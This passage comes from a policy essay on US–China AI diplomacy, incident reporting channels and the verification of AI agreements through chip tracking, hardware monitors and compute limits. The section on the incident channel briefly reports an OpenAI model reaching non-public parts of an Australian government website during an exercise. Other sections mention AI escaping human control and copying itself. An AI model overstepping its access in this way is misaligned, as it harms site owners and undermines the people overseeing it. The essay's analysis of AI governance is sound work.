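Emanuel Adler's case study in *Security Communities* is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It grew out of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every European country, accepted existing borders, promised to respect human rights and agreed to announce large military exercises. Adler thought the great innovation of the Helsinki process was to let the communist states in first and try to teach them its standards afterwards,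 whereas NATO and the European Union mostly admitted states that already met theirs.

The teaching relied on repeated follow-up conferences, which reviewed how well each government had kept its promises. Soviet diplomats therefore had to defend their country's conduct in terms that Moscow had accepted, and dissidents in Moscow and Prague quoted the same promises to their rulers. From 1990 the organisation also practised what Adler calls seminar diplomacy. Generals who had spent their careers planning to fight each other explained their plans face to face, and officers, officials and academics from East and West discussed subjects such as military doctrine and the treatment of minorities.

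In 1975 the members promised 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 extended the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and allowed members to carry out inspections that the host could not refuse. For decades, Moscow had treated such inspections as a cover for spying. In Adler's account, this change looks like learning, but Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in 1985, and a new leader may explain it better than eleven years of conferences.

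Adler described the OSCE as planting the seeds of a security community and did not claim that it had produced one. Its best results came in Estonia and Latvia in the 1990s, where its High Commissioner on National Minorities persuaded both governments to soften laws that disadvantaged Russian speakers. Both countries wanted to join the European Union, which gave them a strong reason to listen. Russia had no such incentive. OSCE monitors had worked in eastern Ukraine since 2014, but after Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, it refused to extend their mandate, and the mission closed.

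### NATO and Russia

NATO and Russia built more official channels and shared institutions than Washington and Beijing have ever had. Russian soldiers served in the NATO-led force in Bosnia from 1996. The two sides created a Permanent Joint Council in 1997 and replaced it in 2002 with a NATO–Russia Council, where Russia sat as an equal with each ally. They worked together on rescuing submarine crews and training anti-drug police for Afghanistan. Through the OSCE, they also exchanged military data and inspected each other's forces.

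The councils tended to stop working when relations were worst. Russia walked out in 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. NATO suspended meetings in 2008 after Russia's war with Georgia and ended practical cooperation in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea. The NATO–Russia Council last met on 12 January 2022, six weeks before the invasion of Ukraine.

For *International Security in Practice* (2010), the political scientist Vincent Pouliot interviewed NATO and Russian diplomats and officers to find out whether they treated diplomacy as the self-evident way to settle disputes. He found that they used it routinely but did not take it for granted, which he attributed to a disagreement over rank. NATO officials thought the end of the Cold War had shown that their practices worked, and they expected Russia to learn from them. Russian officials regarded their country as a great power and did not accept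 that role. Moscow went along for a few years, but as NATO expanded and used force in the Balkans, Russian diplomats returned to older habits of rivalry. NATO's eastern members took this as proof that Russia had never changed.

A realist would say that NATO and Russia quarreled over NATO's expansion and Russia's recovery, and that no council could have settled the dispute. Pouliot's evidence does not rule this out, since people also quarrel about rank when power is at stake. Either way, regular meetings and military transparency did not create dependable expectations of peace. His finding is especially relevant to China, which would be no more willing than Russia to be taught by the United States, so a body like the OSCE could work between the AI powers only if each side had something to teach the other.

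### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two sides' accounts. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and had complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and had complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, while China sent mainly the diplomats who handle North America. Beijing seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship.

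The one substantive result came that November in Lima, Peru, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was sensible but required little of either side, because the United States had already adopted the policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and neither president was likely to hand that decision to a machine. The statement also included no way to verify compliance.

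The Geneva talks then lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames staffing, because the generalist diplomats who ran the talks had neither the technical knowledge nor the authority to deal with frontier models. The change of president seems at least as good an explanation. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and more interested in chip controls, and such an administration could have dropped talks run by technical experts just as easily.

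### From Beijing to Shenzhen

AI talks resumed in 2026 through a series of meetings between Trump and Xi. Four days after the Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington did not announce the same. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while competing. Bessent was more positive, saying the two countries would work out how to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

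US and Chinese officials held their first discussion of AI under the Trump administration in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that week Xi paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

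Each government published its own account of these agreements:

| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | No formal announcement of an AI dialogue | The presidents agreed to hold one |
| Name of the dialogue, September | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Date of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Expected work | Risks and benefits, and, according to Bessent, methods of testing models before release | Risks and benefits |
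| Military AI, Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in major military action, according to Bessent | No mention of military decisions in Xinhua's account, though Xi said that AI must always remain under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' September texts side by side, and they are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's official text kept "AI". The name has no practical effect, but it is a bad sign that the two governments could not publish the same version of an agreement about a word.

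The gap over testing matters more. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, but China's public summary does not list this work. Of everything on the agenda, this exchange comes closest to the OSCE's seminars. American and Chinese engineers would explain how they look for dangerous abilities, and each side would have something to learn. The exchange could also change minds, because an official who has watched the other side try to restrain its own models has some evidence about what that side fears.

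Bessent is also the main source for the Shenzhen agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes several descriptions of it that he gave on television the next day. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would be a large concession. Warships of both countries carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a human decision, and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons require human judgment over the use of force but don't require a person to approve each shot. The narrower version would require very little, since neither government is known to plan a major operation that an AI would launch by itself.

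*Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, does not mention military AI. Beijing may accept Bessent's description of the pledge and have left it out, but it can deny having made the pledge as long as only the American side has described it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote at the end of November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge extends the principle of the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons, but it is currently a weaker commitment because the White House put the Lima wording in writing.

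### Whether the November exchange took place

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news service Wallstreetcn in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent said in his November speech that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

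The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. If that conversation counts as a session of the dialogue, the two governments kept their written promise to hold one. No public report of a separate session had appeared by 5 December. Officials may have met quietly, but both governments had good reason to publicise a meeting they had promised. More probably, they treated the summit as the session or missed the date. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

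### Who runs the dialogue

This dialogue differs from the one in Geneva because of the trade negotiators' role. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the Beijing summit, argues that trade teams offer a comparatively frequent and stable channel, and that AI talks under them are likely to lean towards matters such as export controls. He and Bessent's teams had held eight rounds of consultations by September and know each other well, which supports the point about stability. But the arrangement ties AI safety to a trade truce that expires on 10 January. Negotiators can cancel a meeting about dangerous models because of a dispute over magnets, or offer safety talks in exchange for chips.

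Neither government has an obvious institution to send to a technical meeting. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the largest group of government experts on testing frontier models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. Its weakness showed in April 2026, when the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Bessent has influence with the president, but he has a small staff and his department has little background in AI. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in AI, and none is clearly in charge of assessing the risks of frontier models.

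Asia Society expects that building a layered system of technical and political talks will take at least one or two years. It suggests starting with risks that both governments already recognise, such as AI that helps someone make nuclear or biological weapons, because neither wants third parties to acquire such weapons. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such risks since 2024, so the American side, at least, has people who know the work and hold security clearances.

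Former American officials had made a more self-interested case for the talks that summer. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their view that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They are probably right, and the argument may be needed to win support for the talks in Washington. But Chinese officials can read it too, and they will be careful about what they reveal to people looking for vulnerabilities.

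For now the dialogue manages a rivalry. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) similarly predicted after the Beijing summit that future engagement would limit risks and test commitments without resolving core conflicts. Even the term both governments use for the relationship they want, "strategic stability", comes from nuclear deterrence, where it means a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. They don't mean quite the same thing by it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the May summit and found that Washington presented a set of deals while Beijing presented a doctrine. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which may show whether they can reconcile their ideas of it.

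### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Bessent has described the incident channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own AI models. As of 17 November, EconoTimes found nothing public about three basic matters:

- Staffing: neither government has named the office that would send or receive an alert.
- Threshold: there is no agreed list or definition of incidents serious enough to report.
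- Follow-up: neither side has undertaken to investigate, answer questions or send a second message.

An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold is difficult to set. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any individual's records. Washington would owe Beijing no warning under a narrow definition, since no Chinese system was involved, but it would under a broad one, because a model that can do this in Australia might do it in China next. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

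Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow signed a short memorandum creating a direct link for use "in time of emergency". The memorandum did not define an emergency, but it specified the cable route and equipment, and each government promised to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link opened that August, and operators tested it around the clock.

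The Washington–Moscow hotline was first put to serious use during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate and help. Soviet commanders who saw those aircraft on radar might otherwise have thought they were hostile.

The nuclear hotline, set up in 1963, worked for eight years without rules about what to report. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The AI channel could therefore still work without a reporting threshold. Its lack of a known recipient is more worrying, because in 1963 each side knew who would receive its messages.

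The AI channel also has a harder task. Johnson was explaining movements that the Soviet Union could already see. A government that reports a runaway AI model would often be telling its rival something new, including how capable the model was and how poorly its makers controlled it. The government would also depend on a private company to notice the incident and report it promptly. The rival would then have to decide whether to believe the report, because a state that had attacked its network on purpose would also say that a model had done it by accident.

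Past behaviour gives some reason to doubt that both sides would answer a hotline. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had set up a direct line fifteen years earlier. Beijing had also cancelled several military talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. Chinese strategists have argued that too many safeguards encourage American ships and aircraft to take risks near China's coast. A government that holds this view will sometimes refuse to talk in order to send a message.

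The Chinese and US militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). If they sign it, the AI channel could use its procedures and perhaps some of its duty officers. However well they worked, both arrangements would still be part of managed deterrence, as the nuclear hotline was.

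### Scientists and private experts

Track II dialogue brings together scholars, retired officials and other private experts from rival states. They can discuss things that officials can't, because nobody takes their words as a commitment. The hope is that they will form what political scientist Peter Haas, in a 1992 article, called an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for testing those beliefs, and a policy goal. Haas argued that governments turn to such experts when they face a complicated problem and don't know where their interests lie. The experts gain lasting influence if they get positions in government.

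Missile defence is the best-known example from the Cold War. At a summit in June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only speed up the arms race. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the treaty limiting such defences. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives part of the credit to Soviet scientists who had debated the subject for years with Americans, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, and took the argument back to the Soviet Union. It also mattered that both countries had found missile defence expensive and easy to overwhelm. But they could have built fewer defences for those reasons without accepting the idea that each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable.

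AI has the beginnings of such a community. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Western and Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. These scientists share a policy goal and a causal belief that more capable AI could escape human control. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, working in part on shared definitions of terms.

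There is little evidence that any of this has changed policy. The Lima statement is the most promising case, since private experts from both countries had discussed AI in military command for years beforehand, which may have made it easier for Beijing to agree. But no public record shows a Chinese official changing position because of those discussions, and American diplomats had been asking China directly for the same commitment. Bessent's agenda for 2026 also resembles what the scientists had requested, especially on testing before release, but public alarm about AI that summer and autumn explains his interest at least as well.

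Haas's second condition, that experts hold positions in government, is the harder to meet. CAISI's experience suggests that an American expert can lose such a position because of a former employer. People in power also agree less than the scientists do. In September, Trump dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state media described an American executive's warnings as a way to give the United States the advantage. The Soviet scientists of the 1960s were better placed, because officials in both capitals at least agreed that a nuclear war would be a disaster.

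AI researchers also have more to hide from each other than most Pugwash physicists did. Many work for competing companies, and a good method for testing a model can reveal how to build a better one. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests that the official dialogue should start with limited, nonsensitive technical information. Track II groups could prepare for this by agreeing on a few example incidents for the alert channel. This would help crisis management modestly, and participants would get to know the officials who might later call them.

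### Wider bodies

China wants the United Nations to play the central role in international discussions of AI. The United States has resisted this under both Biden and Trump. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI.

The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue among governments. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence about AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. In time, the panel could do what Haas described, because American and Chinese officials might both accept findings that neither country had produced alone. That will be difficult while Washington objects to the panel. The Global Dialogue gives every country a chance to speak, but it is too large to handle a crisis between two of them.

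In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). The United States has its own group. In November 2026 it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, and China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive circles, as Zeng Yue of China News Service reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Such groups may build trust among their members, but between the two leading powers they look more like the beginnings of rival camps. That would change for China's group if the United States joined it.

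Britain's proposal has the advantage that both rivals would take part in the talks. In a November 2026 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If governments agreed on what counts as an incident for public disclosure, Washington and Beijing could use the same definition in their private channel, and neither would have to accept one written by the other.

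## Transparency and verification

Governments could report AI incidents to each other, as they would under Britain's compact, and still build whatever they liked. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit what they build, each would want verification (technical or on-site checks that the other was complying). Such checks let states cooperate without trusting each other, because a government that expects to catch cheating early risks less by signing. Members of a mature security community don't need verification to predict each other's behavior. Britain, for example, does not inspect France's nuclear warheads and does not feel less safe as a result.

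A security community and managed deterrence can look alike from outside for years, since in both nobody cheats and nobody is surprised. For rivals who hope to become a community, it matters a great deal whether inspection can build the confidence that makes inspectors unnecessary or can only substitute for it.

### Whether inspection leads to trust

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the East–West arms treaties with making the competition steadier and more predictable. Predictability was one of Deutsch's three conditions for a security community, but here it lasted only as long as the treaties. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine and about 35 years after American and Soviet inspectors first visited each other's missile sites.

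Adler and Barnett regard the closing of verification bodies as the most telling sign that suspicion is fading, but inspections can end for other reasons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and allowed inspections for a fixed period, which ended in 2001. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that the time limit helped keep each side from learning too much about the other's military units and installations. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

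Like restraint under threat of sabotage, a clean inspection record is weak evidence of a state's motives. Argentina and Brazil, which did come to trust each other, had mostly reconciled before they created their joint inspectorate, ABACC. Inspection probably can't produce trust by itself, but it can prevent false alarms and give two governments some years without a crisis, during which trust may grow for other reasons.

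### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that enemies seldom agree to inspection, even if it could help them, because any deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the weaknesses it finds than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the two states keep arming although both would prefer a bargain.

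Leaving out the discount that their model applies to the future, the first requirement is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat stands to lose multiplied by the chance of discovery, which counts every successful effort as discovered. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

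With invented values of 10 for *S*, 40 for *G* and 1 for *k*, monitoring must catch about 63% of unfinished secret efforts if each has a 20% chance of success per period, and about 87% if that chance rises to 25%. If inspections thorough enough to catch more than 75% would also teach the inspecting state how to attack, a deal is possible only in the slower case. Anything that speeds up secret AI research therefore makes agreement harder, even if neither government becomes more hostile.

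In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the cheating, because the two states could make monitoring as thorough as they needed. The obstacle is that inspectors also learn things that are militarily useful. Verification therefore still requires some trust. A government with good inspectors need not trust its rival to comply, but the inspected government must still believe that its rival won't misuse what the inspectors find.

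Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996, but he went on obstructing inspectors because he did not trust them with information about his own security. They wanted to search palaces where he lived and question the office that had concealed the programmes, which was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of guilt.

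Rivals have sometimes found a way around the problem. Warships between the world wars were too big to hide and took years to build, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Satellites later made it possible to count missile silos. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. It later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Much of the research on AI verification aims to develop an equivalent of that sensor.

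### Four things to inspect

An AI agreement could allow inspection of data-centre locations, chip counts, training runs, or the models themselves. Inspectors learn more about compliance as they get closer to the models, but they also see more that is worth stealing.

The locations of data centres are the least sensitive information to share. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An agreed list of sites would help each government notice new construction and decide where to send inspectors, though it would not show what the machines were doing. The list would also identify targets, which matters if the two countries are threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This adds little risk for large commercial sites, since satellites can already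 see them, but both militaries would be more reluctant to disclose their own data centres.

Counting a country's chips gives an upper limit on how much training it can do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, showing that it had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. But it had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

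A full count of AI chips would reveal how large a project each country could undertake. Companies guard this information even within their own countries. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of what the company keeps private for commercial reasons. An honest Chinese count would also show Washington how many chips had reached China despite US export controls, and therefore how well those controls were working.

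Inspecting training runs would give more direct assurance. Inspectors could establish whether a run stayed below an agreed size, or whether a developer carried out the promised safety tests before releasing a model. But records of a run reveal how a lab divides its compute, and anyone who repeats part of the run to check the records needs the lab's code and data.

The model itself would be the best evidence of what it can do, but it is also the most dangerous thing to show a rival. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Revealing algorithms is riskier in one way, because an inspector who has understood a better training method can't unlearn it.

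Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less of a burden on a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the sites, than on a closed one where the military owns them. By that reasoning, the United States should find inspection easier to accept than China would. But the country that leads in AI has more in its data centres worth copying, so each government would have its own reason to refuse.

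### How AI differs from missiles

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy rely on them. Long-range missiles are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and have few other uses, which helped make arms control possible. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but its range of uses is narrow, so states could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else. Military and civilian uses of AI are also hard to tell apart, and AI is coming into use almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" with cyber and space weapons, where attempts at arms control have nearly always failed.

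Inspectors also have nothing suitable to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that treaty verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks produce their answers, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

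The prediction about the dead zone applies best to a rule that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. If a rule capped the size of every training run, inspectors would only have to tell training from the everyday running of finished models. That is still hard, but it is a narrower and more technical problem than telling military runs from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. Each government would watch for harmful uses of AI, but would respond only after the damage was done.

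Under any rule, AI is harder to control than missiles because it can be copied. Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile can confirm that it has been destroyed. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) notes that the weights of leading open models take up about one terabyte and that ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips, and he calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. An agreement is therefore much more likely to work if it takes effect before anyone trains the model it is meant to prevent.

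Research also reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, it would take 10,000 after roughly two years at the slow rate, or in under seven months at the fast one. A site with about 10,000 chips is the smallest that satellites reliably find. An agreement that limits compute would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well.

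In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Barnett examines how inspectors could verify limits on AI research. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both the compute and the people. Barnett suggests interviewing those few researchers regularly, but he expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can do the research.

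Finally, private companies do much of the work on frontier AI, whereas governments own their missiles. Each government would therefore have to persuade or compel its own firms to admit foreign inspectors. Chemical companies similarly pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets during negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Governments still reached that agreement, so commercial secrecy need not prevent one on AI. The AI case is harder, though, because an AI lab's best training method is both a trade secret and part of what a rival state fears, whereas a chemical firm's recipe for a dye was of no strategic interest to a rival.

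### The main proposals

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that each country's declared uses of compute are what it says they are, and that it has no large undeclared ones. The paper describes six layers of verification for doing this. Each should eventually be able to verify compliance on its own, so that the others would still work if one failed.

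| Layer | What it could check | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | Records of what each chip has done | Needs more research, and insecure chips may need replacing | Both sides must trust the chip's suppliers |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs more research, but could go onto existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
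| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs more research, but could go onto existing chips | Analysis probably needs a separate computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Any breach that staff know about | Could start soon | Depends on whether interviewers can detect lies |
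| National intelligence | Any breach | In use already | Third parties cannot easily check the evidence |

The hardware layers could provide the most precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could evade them until research advances considerably. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but they depend most on how free people are to talk. An engineer who reports a violation to foreign inspectors needs protection from her own government, which may be the violator.

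The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. It also cannot show that the rule is a good one, since two countries could both keep every training run below an agreed size and then find that the limit was too high.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from three things that a government might want to know, and match methods to each:

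- To find out where a rival's chips are, inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would spare them most of the visits, but need better protection against tampering.
- To confirm that nobody is carrying out a very large training run, a data centre could account for all its chip hours, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work on machines that both sides trust. Operators could also limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. The chips could then still answer users' questions but would be inefficient for large training runs.
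- To check that a safety test is authentic, secure hardware could confirm that the model tested is the model in use. Simple versions of this are close to ready, but may not withstand an attack by a state.

Most of these methods need years of development. Even an authentic test can miss a dangerous ability, because the science of testing AI is immature. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because greater access can often make up for missing technology. They are probably right about feasibility, but by Coe and Vaynman's argument, greater access is the substitute that most harms the inspected state's security. Inspectors have to see more when the devices can do less, so an agreement signed soon would have a worse trade-off between transparency and security than one signed after the technology had matured.

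*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest equivalent to the INF sensor. A small processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and handle all data entering or leaving the chip. It could sign a statement that training a model had taken less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything about the method. If anyone interfered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip.

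Coe and Vaynman say that an outside monitor that both sides trusted would in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. Petrie and colleagues want the device to be that monitor, with a public design that both sides could audit. It could verify a chip's approximate location, the size of a training run, or a model's score on an agreed test. It would give no information about chips that lacked it, and a good score would prove only what the test measured. They are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones may be less secure. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version might take less than two years to design and test. In August 2026, however, Barnett wrote that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

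The device could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a chip whose owner had not installed a required update. Petrie and colleagues expect American export controls to help drive its early development, so Beijing would have good reason to see it as another American chokepoint. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could jointly control the rules, but this would address Beijing's concern only if China had a real veto and could inspect the factories that made the device.

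### A closing window and a shrinking response time

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements by task. The proposals focused mostly on supervising chips in known facilities, and less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They think a strict enough regime could handle known facilities and new chips today. Finding hidden capacity fails first as the compute needed for a violation falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. On this view, an agreement reached early, while dangerous projects are still large, has the least hidden capacity to worry about.

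Barnett concludes that governments could lose the option of restraint before they decide to use it. He thinks they could reverse some obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspections. Others, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible to undo, and nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment. He recommends that governments track existing chips, develop monitoring technology and keep chip production in few hands. The last recommendation conflicts with China's five-year plan, which aims to end that concentration. Concentrated production makes chips easy to count, but it also lets Washington cut off China's supply.

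Even a successful agreement might last only a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. If the lagging country secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but fewer than 6 after two years. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of the pause.

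With Gan's illustrative numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the money and effort that monitoring requires extends it to 31.8. If monitoring requires twice as much, the pause is not worth starting. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause. A treaty that also slowed chip production should last longer, because the growing stock of chips shortens the response time. But Gan doesn't count the risk of exposing military secrets, which worries Coe and Vaynman. Including it would make agreement harder still.

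Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but might if they came to see them as the only alternative to a race towards catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. For now, he suggests that Washington and Beijing tell each other where their major data centres are and how their models are progressing. Each government would give up little by disclosing the locations, but would hesitate to report its progress honestly because that information would be far more useful to its rival.

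### Evaluators inside American labs

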